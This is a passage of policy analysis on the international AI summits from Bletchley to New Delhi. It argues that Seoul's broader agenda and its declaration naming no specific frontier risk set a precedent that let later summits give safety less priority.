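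Later officials also tend to remember Seoul as a safety summit. In Paris, governments commended Seoul and Bletchley for their work on AI safety. EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a Swiss government discussion paper on hosting the Geneva meeting, says that Paris, unlike Bletchley and Seoul, did not concentrate on risks and safety. The summits' outputs fit this account, with the sharpest break coming after Seoul. Seoul produced a ministers' text on weapons and loss of control and a set of company commitments about severe risk, while Paris produced nothing of the kind.

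Seoul arguably had a smaller effect, which was to make it easier for later hosts to give safety less priority. It was the first summit to put innovation and inclusivity on the same level as safety. Safety had been the reason for meeting at Bletchley, so a host who gave it less priority would have had to explain why. Once leaders had declared three goals without ranking them, a later host could change the order and still appear to continue the series. Nobody has produced a French or Indian document that uses this reasoning, and France seems not to have relied on it. It is more plausible that New Delhi did, because its organisers could cite two earlier summits with broad agendas, though Paris was the more recent precedent.

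The leaders in Seoul may have set a more important precedent by naming no specific frontier risk in their declaration. The texts from Paris and New Delhi did not name any either. This did limited damage in Seoul, because the ministers and the companies described those risks in documents of their own, but the later summits had no such documents.
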